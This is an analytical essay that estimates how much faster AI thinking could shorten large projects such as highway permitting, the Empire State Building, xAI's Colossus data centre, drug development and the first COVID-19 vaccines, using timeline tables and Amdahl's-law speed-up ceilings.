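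So far, AI tools have mainly helped with writing reviews. PermitAI, a government project led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, helps officials search old reviews, sort public comments and draft new sections. Its developers intend it for roads and bridges as well as energy projects, according to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting*. In the project's evaluation, AI drafting saved one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of a section's drafting time, according to Department of Energy slides. The lead researcher said the systems still need human oversight (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026).

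A 15% saving in drafting time would shorten a highway project only slightly. Even if a typical 2.2-year review had been waiting on drafting the whole time, the saving would be about four months, or around 2% of a 14-year project (14 years is the midpoint of both the FHWA's and AASHTO's ranges). The 15% is what particular tools saved, and better ones could presumably draft a whole statement in a day. But there seem to be no published measurements of how much AI has shortened a whole highway review.

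### Could faster paperwork shorten the wait?

Many people in the industry think institutional time is largely slow administration that governments could cut. *NEPA changes underway*, from the American road builders' trade association (ARTBA), describes NEPA as a hurdle that can stall important improvements. ARTBA's *Testimony Presented to the House Committee on Natural Resources* says the average impact statement still takes nearly twice the two-year limit. This is consistent with the median of 2.2 years, because a few very long reviews raise the average. For statements finished between 2021 and 2024, the median time to a final decision was 2.5 years and the average was 3.8 years.

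There is good evidence that some of this waiting depends on how quickly officials can read and write. The Corps in Texas told the GAO that incomplete or inaccurate applications lengthened its reviews. In South Carolina, the Corps had to compile more than 3,000 public comments on one road. One airport's runway project was waiting for a fisheries agency that had built up a backlog after an official retired. An AI that checked applications, sorted comments and drafted replies would probably have shortened all three waits.

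Many states pay for extra staff at the agencies that review their road projects, including about 60 positions at the Fish and Wildlife Service. A 2019 Department of Transportation study found that these staff shorten reviews, mainly by getting the agencies to respond sooner. AI that reads the documents faster should therefore also reduce the backlog.

Agencies can also shorten some waits without new technology. After staff at the federal energy regulator finish a gas pipeline's environmental documents, the commissioners still have to approve the pipeline. That step took 178 days under President Biden and 102 under President Trump up to December 2025, according to an analysis cited in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*. The documents were already complete, so the difference may reflect priorities more than how fast anyone thought.

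The time saved depends heavily on who has the faster AI. If only the highway department has it, the department can submit a complete application and answer questions the same day, but its application will still wait in the agency's queue. If the agency has it too, the queue may shrink. That second saving is in institutional time, so the accelerable share doesn't include it.

The midpoints of AASHTO's ranges give a rough total of 14 years for a major highway project: 2.5 years for planning, five for preliminary design and environmental review, 2.5 for final design, 1.5 for land and utilities, and 2.5 for construction. The savings below are guesses, since nobody has measured the thinking time in any of these phases.

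| Assumption | Time saved | Share of 14 years | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: half a year of final design and half a year of the preliminary phase | 1 year | 7% | 1.08 |
| High: all of final design and half of the preliminary phase | 5 years | 36% | 1.6 |
| Agencies also think faster: all of both phases | 7.5 years | 54% | 2.2 |

The low estimate assumes that most of the design work overlaps with surveys, consultations and reviews that faster thinking would not shorten. The high estimate assumes very little overlap. The last row assumes even larger savings, because it leaves no time for drilling test holes, hearing from the public or going to court. The road would still take six and a half years, with four years for buying land, moving utilities and construction, and two and a half for getting the project chosen and funded.

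## The Empire State Building and an AI data centre

Major highways usually take longer to prepare than to build, but some privately funded projects have moved much faster. The Empire State Building in New York opened 21 months after its owners set up a company to build it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says it built its first large data centre in 122 days. The builders of both projects found ways to shorten execution time, which the estimates for earlier cases mostly took as given.

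### The Empire State Building, 1929–1931

The businessman John Raskob and his partners chartered their company on 4 August 1929. That month its president, Al Smith, a former governor of New York, announced that the building would open on 1 May 1931, when many of the city's leases traditionally expired. The dates below come from Kalayjian's *Owner, Architect, Builder, Banker* (1996), a thesis on two Manhattan skyscrapers, and from the trade magazine ENR's *The ‘Race Into the Sky’ That Built the Empire State Building*.

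| Date | Design | Site |
|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | Owners hire the architects and the contractor | |
| 1 October or 1 November 1929 | | Crews begin demolishing the old Waldorf-Astoria Hotel |
| November 1929 | Preliminary drawings complete | Demolition continues |
| Mid-January 1930 | Steel drawings complete | Demolition continues |
| 22 January 1930 | Other design work continues | Excavation begins |
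| 17 March 1930 | | Foundation work begins |
| 7 April 1930 | | First steel column |
| 19 September 1930 | | Steel frame reaches the main roof |
| 11 April 1931 | | Building complete |
| 1 May 1931 | | Opening |

The architect, William Lamb, sketched the design in two weeks, according to Bluebeam's *How the Empire State Building’s Construction Remains a Wonder*. He drew on an earlier tower his firm had designed as a tobacco company's headquarters in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The owners had also left him few choices. The National Park Service's *National Historic Landmark Nomination* quotes their requirements: a fixed budget, a limestone exterior, office space no more than 28 feet deep, as many storeys of such space as possible, and completion by 1 May 1931.

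Under Smith's schedule, construction would start before the design documents were complete. The engineers drew the steel frame while crews were pulling down the hotel, and finished the drawings about a week before excavation began. The mills then made the steel in small lots. The site had no storage space, so the builders ordered steel for two floors at a time. On average, each piece was in its final position four days after it left the furnace. Other crews followed the steel upwards, fitting window frames from May 1930 and exterior stone from June, when the frame had reached only the 26th floor. In July the steel crews put up 22 storeys in 22 working days.

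The Empire State Building took 635 days from the company's charter to the opening. If planning ended when demolition began, it took 58 or 89 of those days (9% or 14%), depending on the source, and the project would have been at most 1.16 times as fast if planning had taken no time. If planning ended when foundation work began, it took 225 days (35%), and that limit rises to 1.55 times.

The higher figure is misleading because demolition and excavation took up most of the extra time. The hotel would still have had to be demolished if the drawings had been complete on 4 August. Even 14% is probably too high, since the owners also spent those first weeks hiring firms and preparing to empty the hotel.

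### Why the building went up so fast

Worldwide Plaza, a later Manhattan skyscraper, shows how much execution time can vary. Finished in 1989, it has about the same floor area as the Empire State Building and needed a third as much steel, but it took 31 months to build. Kalayjian gives 18 months for the Empire State Building, including most of the demolition. *Craft Construction, Mass Construction, Lean Construction*, by Partouche, Sacks and Bertelsen, compares 28 tall buildings from 1914 to 2007, and none went up faster than the Empire State Building.

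Some of this speed came from the design. The contractor and the architects worked on it together and simplified the outer wall. Vertical metal strips separated the windows from the stone, so masons and window crews did not have to wait for each other. The strips also hid the edges of the stone, so the quarry could cut it roughly and nobody had to finish it on site. The 5,704 metal panels between the windows came in only 18 variations. Partouche and colleagues add that the designers avoided new technology because it might have caused unexpected problems.

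Other advantages had little to do with planning. The stock market crashed just as the project was starting, so labour was plentiful, and suppliers offered low prices and short delivery times. The building was also simpler than a modern one. According to the consultancy Akerlof, mechanical, electrical and plumbing work made up less than 15% of its cost, but can make up more than half the cost of a modern high-rise.

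The pace may also have caused deaths. ENR reports five deaths, while Kalayjian counts fourteen by April 1931 and thinks a less aggressive schedule would have been safer. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 13-month difference from Worldwide Plaza came from better planning.

### What the 122 days in Memphis cover

On 2 September 2024 Musk wrote that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for training AI, had come online that weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he added (Fortune, 2024). Counting back from 1 September puts the start at about 2 May, but Fortune also reports that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. xAI may have settled on the site privately before then, or counted from an earlier decision. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says the machine came online in July, which would put the start in March or April. None of these accounts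 describes what happened on the first day.

The 122 days do not include constructing the building, a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, it came with plenty of floor space and an initial 15 megawatts of industrial power. Colossus needed far more power, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier, approved an arrangement for more than 100 megawatts. Even so, xAI often needed power before the grid could supply it, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. xAI also had to obtain the equipment that powered and cooled the chips, and the published timelines don't include the order dates.

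The largest omission may be the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that buying chips takes about half a year for orders of up to a billion dollars. Colossus was a multi-billion-dollar cluster, according to Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, which one of the cluster's suppliers sponsored. If xAI had ordered the chips on the first day and waited half a year, they would have arrived about two months after the cluster was running. So xAI either ordered them earlier or got them unusually quickly. Nvidia's suppliers also needed factories that could make the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to such a factory takes two years.

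Installing the chips took 19 of the 122 days, or 16%, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Most of the rest presumably went on preparing the building, power and cooling, which Introl says xAI did in parallel. No breakdown shows how much of that time was planning.

The 122-day count also covers only the first 100,000 chips. Musk was already planning to double the cluster once he could obtain another 50,000 of a newer chip, and the doubling took roughly 92 more days. Someone who needed 200,000 chips would therefore have waited about 214 days. By early 2026 Colossus had grown to three converted buildings with 770,000 chips and a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant.

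xAI says others had told it to expect 24 months. Taken at face value, 122 days is six times faster. In a statement quoted by the investment firm BOND, the company says it "questioned everything" and removed whatever was unnecessary. The most important step was probably using an empty factory, which took a good idea but not much thinking time. However, if the 24 months included a new building, the two figures do not measure the same work. BOND makes a similar comparison when it notes that an average American house takes 234 days to build. Those 234 days start with work on the site and include putting up the house.

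### Build times for other data centres

The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That figure is probably a better guide than Colossus for someone who has no suitable building. It leaves out much of the planning, because Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun. By then the developer has found the land, has probably designed at least part of the site, and may have spent months arranging for electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that the time it takes to get power matters more to companies' decisions than energy costs or tax incentives.

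Build times seem to be falling. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, examined 138 American projects due to open in 2025. The median build was five months shorter than the time assumed in older planning models, though some of that difference may reflect estimates that were always too long. SynMax attributes the improvement partly to standard designs, which save engineers from reworking the plans for each site.

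Meta saved time in another way, by installing chips in large fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still unfinished. It began clearing one such site on 27 April 2025 and had the first structures up by 22 June. SynMax says this was the fastest project in its data. But Meta's 11 projects, as a group, were slower than the industry average, so the speed came more from the method than from the company using it.

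These figures cover only projects that start. Developers had announced nearly 600 American projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts of capacity. By April, SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, to open that year. A base rate taken from finished buildings would be too optimistic for a project that has only been announced.

### "Think slow, act fast"

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that careful planning makes execution faster. Their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) sums up the advice as "think slow, act fast". In their view, managers who rush into construction miss problems that later cause delays and are much more expensive to fix by then. A long construction period also leaves more time for unexpected events such as a pandemic or a strike.

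The film studio Pixar spends about two years developing a film before the expensive animation begins. Levinson (2023), in *'How Big Things Get Done' Review*, describes how the studio turns a script into about 2,700 storyboards, makes a rough video from them, and shows it to employees who have not worked on the film. It then revises the film and repeats the process, seven or eight times in all. Much of this planning consists of making things and testing them. A faster thinker could revise the script in minutes but would still need people to watch the video.

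Flyvbjerg's database covers more than 16,000 projects. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *‘What’s my Lego?’* reports that 47.9% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the expected benefits. Projects made of many identical parts tend to do well. Solar farms have the best record, while nuclear power plants and the Olympic Games have some of the worst.

These figures show that large projects often miss their targets, but they do not compare the length of planning with the speed of execution. They also measure results against forecasts, and more planning can improve the forecast without making the work any faster. Suppose two identical factories each take seven months to build. If one owner promises six months after a quick look at the plans, and the other promises seven after studying them for longer, only the first factory is late.

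Good management may also explain why careful planning and quick building go together, since an experienced contractor is likely to do both. A solar farm is easy to plan and build because it repeats the same panel. Difficult projects, however, need more planning and take longer to build, so a simple comparison could hide a real benefit from planning. A convincing test would compare similar projects that had different amounts of planning time for reasons unrelated to their difficulty or management.

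Individual cases don't settle the question either. Flyvbjerg and Gardner contrast the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which finished on time, with a small kitchen renovation in Brooklyn, which took eight times longer than planned. But the kitchen's owners had hired an architect, who prepared detailed plans. In New York, a rail link to Grand Central had an approved final design in 2002, but tunnel boring began five years later and the station opened in 2023, 13 years late. The long wait before digging did not lead to a quick finish, though that time may not have been spent on planning.

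The Empire State Building, another of their examples, only partly fits the slogan. The engineers finished the drawings for the steel frame two months before foundation work began, but Donald Friedman, an engineer who co-wrote a book on the building's construction, told Bluebeam that major design decisions were still open when construction began. Flyvbjerg's statement to Sydney Business Insights that the builders "had completely designed the building from top to bottom" is therefore roughly true of the steel frame but not of the whole building.

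The thinking was not especially slow either, if Lamb really sketched the design in two weeks. Flyvbjerg and Gardner themselves attribute the building's success mainly to experienced firms and proven designs. Much of the thinking had therefore been done on earlier buildings, before the 635 days began.

Still, better planning can very likely shorten execution. The simplified wall let two crews work at once, and the Madrid Metro used one basic station design to build 76 stations in eight years. But nobody has shown how large the effect usually is.

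### Faster plans and better plans

Adding one more term to Amdahl's formula accounts for this effect. The new term, r, is the fraction by which a better plan shortens execution:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)(1 − r) + p/s)

As before, p is the share of the project's time that faster thinking can shorten, and s is the gain in thinking speed. In its simplest version, the ten-month factory project has three months of planning, all of it thinking, and seven months of execution. The table compares getting the same plan sooner with getting a plan that takes only five months to carry out (r = 2/7).

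| Plan | Planning | Execution | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months | 1 |
| Original plan, instantly | 0 | 7 months | 7 months | 1.43 |
| Better plan, at human speed | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | 1.25 |
| Better plan, after two months | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months | 1.43 |
| Better plan, after a week | 1 week | 5 months | 5.2 months | 1.91 |
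| Better plan, instantly | 0 | 5 months | 5 months | 2 |

An AI could spend up to two months looking for the better plan and still finish no later than an AI that produced the original plan instantly. If it thought 100 times faster than people, those two months would equal almost 17 years of human thinking. So it would make sense to use much of the extra speed to improve the plan.

Better plans matter even more when thinking takes up little of the schedule. If only half a month of the planning is thinking, doing that thinking instantly but reaching the same plan gives a speed-up of just 1.05. With a better plan that also cut execution to five months, the project would take 7.5 months, a speed-up of 1.33.

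How much a plan can save depends on where the two months come from. Avoiding rework saves at most the time the rework would have taken. Simplifying the design can save more, but the remaining steps still take time. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that a plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, takes four times as long. A better planner could both cut steps and speed up each one on a purely mental task, but on a building site it would save time mostly by cutting steps, because a better plan doesn't make concrete set faster.

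Choosing a quicker route can save the most time, as it may have at xAI's factory, but only if such a route exists. In the example with a custom-built transformer, cutting the building work to five months would save no time, because the transformer would still arrive at the end of month ten. A planner could finish in eight months by redesigning the factory to use a transformer already in stock.

The Empire State Building's owners could have saved at most 89 days by starting demolition on the day they chartered the company. Cutting 22% from the 410 days between the first foundation work and the opening would have saved about as much. That might have been difficult, because the builders had already simplified the design and overlapped most of the work.

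## New drugs from discovery to approval

To bring a new drug to market, a company has to find a promising substance, test it in the laboratory, on animals and then on people, and get a regulator's approval. The tests on people take the longest. They have to run long enough for the drug to take effect and for side effects to appear, whereas a builder can put up the same floor space faster by using a simpler design.

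*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports a widely used estimate by Paul and colleagues (2010) of how long each stage takes.

| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a compound that acts on it | 4.5 |
| Preclinical testing | They check the compound's safety in cells and animals | 1 |
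| Phase 1 | A small group of people takes the drug, mainly to check that it is safe | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | Patients take it in the first real test of whether it works | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 | A larger group of patients takes it to confirm the result | 2.5 |
| Submission to launch | The regulator reviews the evidence and the company starts selling the drug | 1.5 |
| Total | | 13.5 |

If discovery counts as planning and everything after it as execution, planning takes a third of the time. Removing all of the planning would leave nine years, so the process could be at most 1.5 times as fast.

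In 2026 Anthropic announced tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process from idea to pharmacy sped up that much, it would take little more than a year instead of 10 to 15, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by Epstein and Niazi. They do not expect this, because the drugs will still need testing. If only discovery sped up tenfold, it would take about five months instead of four and a half years on Paul's figures, but the whole process would still take nine and a half years.

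Paul's figures imply eight years from the first human trial to launch, and later estimates are similar or longer. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) put the median at about eight years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding those for COVID-19. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (Nuijten and van Gelder, 2026) cites 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020. If the 10.5-year figure is right and the stages before human trials still take 5.5 years, the ceiling falls to 1.4.

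As with the other projects, the total time depends on the start date chosen. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (Odouard, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied nine companies and found a median of 13.5 years from a company's first funding to its drug's approval. One of them, Spark Therapeutics, took only 4.9 years, but it had acquired its gene therapy from an academic institution, and the therapy's first trial had begun in 2007, ten years before approval.

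None of these figures includes the basic research that comes before discovery, where missing ideas can cause long delays. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives the example of CRISPR gene editing. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. As with the Soviet reactor, faster thinking would have helped only if someone had used it to look for the idea.

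### Laboratory work in discovery

Discovery takes lab work as well as thinking, because chemists have to make compounds and biologists have to test them on proteins, cells and animals. Amodei, who used to work in biology, writes that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, and that animal experiments can take months. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

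Better planning with AI can still shorten this work by reducing the number of candidates to test. According to Santoro (2026), the company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas the older approach screened millions of compounds.

AI seems to greatly reduce the time and cost of the work before human trials. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports that a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen found AI was cutting both by as much as 70%. A 70% cut would reduce discovery and preclinical testing from 5.5 years to about 1.7, and the total from 13.5 years to 9.7, making the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. The typical saving is probably smaller, since 70% is the top of the range.

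### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Santoro reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety tests took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to six years. Insilico announced that it had dosed the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The later dates are the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

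| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Target identified | End of 2019 | |
| Candidate ready for safety tests | About mid-2021 | 18 months |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 | About 5 years |
| Last Phase 3 patient joins | November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) | 3 months |
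| Approval | September 2030 (planned) | 6 months |

If Insilico keeps to this schedule, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years. With discovery at the usual speed and the same later stages, it would have taken about 13 to 15 years, so AI will have made the whole project 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Even faster discovery would now save little time, because the 18 months spent on discovery are 14% of the total. Removing them completely would speed up the project by a further factor of only 1.16.

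Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico took about five years to get from its candidate to the first Phase 3 patient. Dosing took up little of that time, since patients in the Phase 2 trials took the drug for only 12 weeks, according to GEN.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip a second, larger Phase 2 trial in China and go straight to Phase 3. Like the Manhattan Project's decision to skip pilot plants, this saves time, but any problems will appear at full scale.

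### Thinking and paperwork in trials

Trials also involve thinking, though it may take up little of the Phase 3 schedule. Rentosertib's trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients, each taking one or the other for 52 weeks. Insilico expects the process to take 48 months from the first patient to approval: 26 for recruitment, 12 waiting for the last patient to finish, one for analysing the results, three for preparing the application and six for the regulator's review. If faster thinking removed all the analysis and preparation, it would save four months, a speed-up of 1.09.

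Recruitment takes more than half of the 48 months. With about 50 sites, each needs to find a patient only every four months on average. Some of this work is administrative, and AI may be able to do it faster. Perrigo (2026) reports in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* that Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs the trials itself, says AI can save up to half of a trial's time. The savings come from tasks such as recruitment and regulatory filings, not from the treatment period. An AI could search medical records for suitable patients in minutes, but the patients would still have to agree to take part.

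More time passes between trials. A presentation published by the think tank ITIF (2024) describes slower recruitment and more "white space" between phases. Companies presumably use some of these gaps to analyse results and design the next trial, but they may also be raising money or waiting for permission.

Errors can cause longer delays. Brown and colleagues estimate that needing more than one round of review adds 1.8 years to a drug's clinical development. A faster thinker might have submitted a better application the first time, but could not have made up for weak evidence. Experience seems to help too. Vertex's fourth approved drug for cystic fibrosis took 1,043 days from first human trial to approval, while each of its first three took more than 2,000. Some of the thinking had already been done on earlier projects, as with the Empire State Building.

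The estimates below use Paul's total of 13.5 years. They are rough, since none of these sources measures thinking time across the whole process.

| Assumption | Time saved | Share of 13.5 years | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of discovery and nothing else | 4.5 years | 33% | 1.5 |
| Low: one year of discovery and four months of trials | 1.3 years | 10% | 1.11 |
| High: all but nine months of discovery, and eight months of each trial phase | 5.75 years | 43% | 1.7 |
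| Regulators also think faster: the high estimate plus all the time from submission to launch | 7.25 years | 54% | 2.2 |

The low estimate assumes that most of discovery is laboratory work and that companies plan each trial while the previous one is running. The high estimate leaves nine months for laboratory work because that is the shortest time Insilico reports for finding a drug candidate from scratch. This estimate is probably too high, since Insilico must have saved some time by making and testing fewer compounds rather than by thinking faster.

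The last row is only possible if regulators adopt AI as well. If they don't, faster discovery could lengthen the wait for approval. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he worried that AI would discover so many drugs that the approval process would get "jammed up".

### Could trials take only a year?

The estimates so far assume that the drugs themselves stay the same. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that AI will find much better drugs and that these will be faster to test. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so it takes a huge study to show whether it is worth using. He thinks drugs that work very well could take about a year "end-to-end", and cites the COVID-19 vaccines as a partial precedent.

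In the interview, Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei said that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then suggested assuming that they would take a year.

Ruxandra Teslo, co-founder of a project to reform clinical trials, published a reply the same month, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She attributes the one-year figure in the interview to Amodei, although in the transcript it is Patel's. This makes little difference to her argument, because Amodei gives much the same figure in his essay.

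Teslo says the one-year prediction confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. AI might raise that percentage, but hospitals would still have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see a result.

Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats whose bones respond much as human bones do, so they can tell early which drugs are likely to work. As a result, 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of 58% across all diseases. But because fractures are rare, the trials typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to record enough of them. The trials cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs are now in late-stage development.

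This is strong evidence that a high chance of success does not make a trial fast. However, Amodei's essay is about the size of a drug's effect, and a drug can be almost certain to work and still prevent only a few fractures. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 330 fractures for a 90% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30% of them, but only about 90 for a drug that prevents half. With the same number of patients, the trial of the more effective drug would take less than a third as long.

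So Amodei is right that better drugs can have faster trials, if "better" means having larger effects. But a trial cannot be shorter than the time the drug takes to show its benefit. Teslo's most extreme example is ageing, where researchers might have to follow people for decades to show that a drug extends healthy life.

### Smaller trials and early stopping

Rentosertib's Phase 3 schedule provides a rough test of the one-year figure. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug twice as effective would need about 80 patients instead of 320. At the same rate, recruiting them would take six and a half months.

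Researchers can also stop a trial early if the first results are overwhelmingly good. Stopping once half of rentosertib's patients had finished would save 13 months. Teslo mentions early stopping but says it is not a general solution. One limitation is that even the first patients to finish must take the drug for a year.

The alternatives in this table are hypothetical, and all times are in months.

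| Schedule | Recruitment | Follow-up of last patient needed | Analysis and application | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico's plan | 26 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Stopped when half the patients have finished | 13 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 35 |
| Drug twice as effective | 6.5 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 28.5 |
| Same, with a result after 12 weeks | 6.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Same, with instant analysis and application | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 15.5 |
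| Same, with a 75-day review | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 12 |

Phase 3 and approval could therefore take a year, but only if all these improvements happened together. The 75-day review is the fastest in Brown and colleagues' data, and the FDA normally aims for six to ten months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that Phase 2 patients taking 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity within 12 weeks. But a 12-week trial of 80 people would probably miss rare side effects and could not show whether the benefit lasted.

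Phases 1 and 2 would also have to come first. To fit everything into a year, a company would need to combine the phases or shorten them too.

Regulators can sometimes do without a trial of effectiveness. Epstein and Niazi give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs. Laboratory tests can often compare the copy with the original so closely that another trial would add little. But Epstein and Niazi think no prediction could replace a trial for a new Alzheimer's drug whose target nobody has tested in people.

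### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and predicts it. For example, they can measure tumour size instead of survival, or bone density instead of fractures. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell some drugs on this kind of evidence while they run further trials.

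The lung cancer drug sotorasib is one of the fastest examples. Its developer, Amgen, extended the first trial as soon as the drug showed signs of working, instead of starting a separate Phase 2. Tumours responded in about 36% of patients, and the FDA approved the drug about 2.8 years after the first human trial began, according to Smith and colleagues.

Brown and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval shortens clinical development by three years, from a typical 9.1 years. Some of this saving may arise because the programme attracts drugs with unusually clear effects, which would have been quick to test anyway. Their figure also excludes the time needed to finish the confirmatory trials. Osimertinib, another lung cancer drug, had the shortest development time in their data, at 984 days, but its full approval came more than 16 months later.

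The fastest of the 405 drugs in that study took 984 days, or 2.7 years, to go through trials, so Amodei's figure of one year would require a drug to go almost three times as fast. That may still be possible, because most of those drugs had modest effects, if Amodei is right, and regulators had little reason to hurry. But a year looks more like a best case for a few diseases than a typical figure.

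Surrogate endpoints could help most with slow diseases such as osteoporosis, but researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts the outcome. Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The data were scattered among different companies, nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. Together, these were a bigger obstacle than the science. An AI could have analysed the data quickly, but the companies would still have had to share them first.

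### Will AI find drugs that work better?

Amodei's argument depends on AI finding drugs with large effects, and the early evidence is mixed. Santoro describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. In Phase 1, 80 to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is the usual rate. The sample was small, and researchers designed the molecules with much weaker AI than exists now. Newer systems may do better, but it will take years of trials to find out.

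A higher success rate would help even if trials became no faster, because the 13.5 years apply only to drugs that succeed. Boston Consulting Group expects the chance that an AI-designed drug reaches the market to rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. A company would then need an average of about 6 to 11 attempts per approved drug, instead of 10 to 20. Companies can make many attempts at once, so this would not necessarily halve the wait for a working drug. It would help more with diseases that have only one or two candidate drugs, where a failure can mean starting again from discovery.

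Teslo thinks AI will need much more data from human trials before it can reliably predict which drugs will work, so she wants small early trials to start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most of these trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, while American companies must also apply to the FDA. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time.

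## The first COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines, which Amodei cites as a partial precedent for one-year drug development, took almost no time to design. The American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days after China shared the genome of the new coronavirus. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use 340 days later, on 18 December 2020. Designing it instantly would have made the project only 1.006 times as fast.

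Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that cells use as instructions for making a protein. Here the protein is the spike on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise the virus by it. The vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech works the same way, and the FDA authorised it a week earlier.

### What filled the 342 days

*Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Zhang and Holmes, 2020), the online post that made the genome public, is dated 10 January. Moderna counted from 11 January in its announcement, which Pharma's Almanac (2020) reprinted. The dates up to February come from that announcement, and most of the dates from November onwards come from the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020).

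| Step | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 7–24 February | 17 | 5% |
| Preparing to give the first dose | 24 February–16 March | 21 | 6% |
| Phases 1 and 2, up to the start of Phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Phase 3, up to the first count of infections | 27 July–7 November | 103 | 30% |
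| More follow-up, analysis and application | 7–30 November | 23 | 7% |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

Moderna made the first batch before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked in animals. Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020) gives 37 days from the genome's release to the first evidence of an immune response in mice, more than a week after the batch was complete. Moderna also began production without waiting for outside money. According to Clinical Trials Arena, CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, agreed to pay for manufacturing a little over a week after the design was final. *The 2020 Pandemic* says the first human trial started after 42 days, but the vials left the factory that day, and the first volunteer received a dose three weeks later.

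The longest stage was testing doses. Phase 1 tested four doses in 120 people, and Phase 2 compared two of them in 600. Before Phase 3 could start, Moderna needed antibody and safety results from Phase 1, a safety report from Phase 2, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals without making the disease worse (Moderna, 2020). The two injections are four weeks apart and antibodies take time to develop, so testing even one group takes about six weeks. The other three months were presumably spent recruiting further groups, analysing results, preparing 99 trial sites and making enough vaccine for about 15,000 people, though nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

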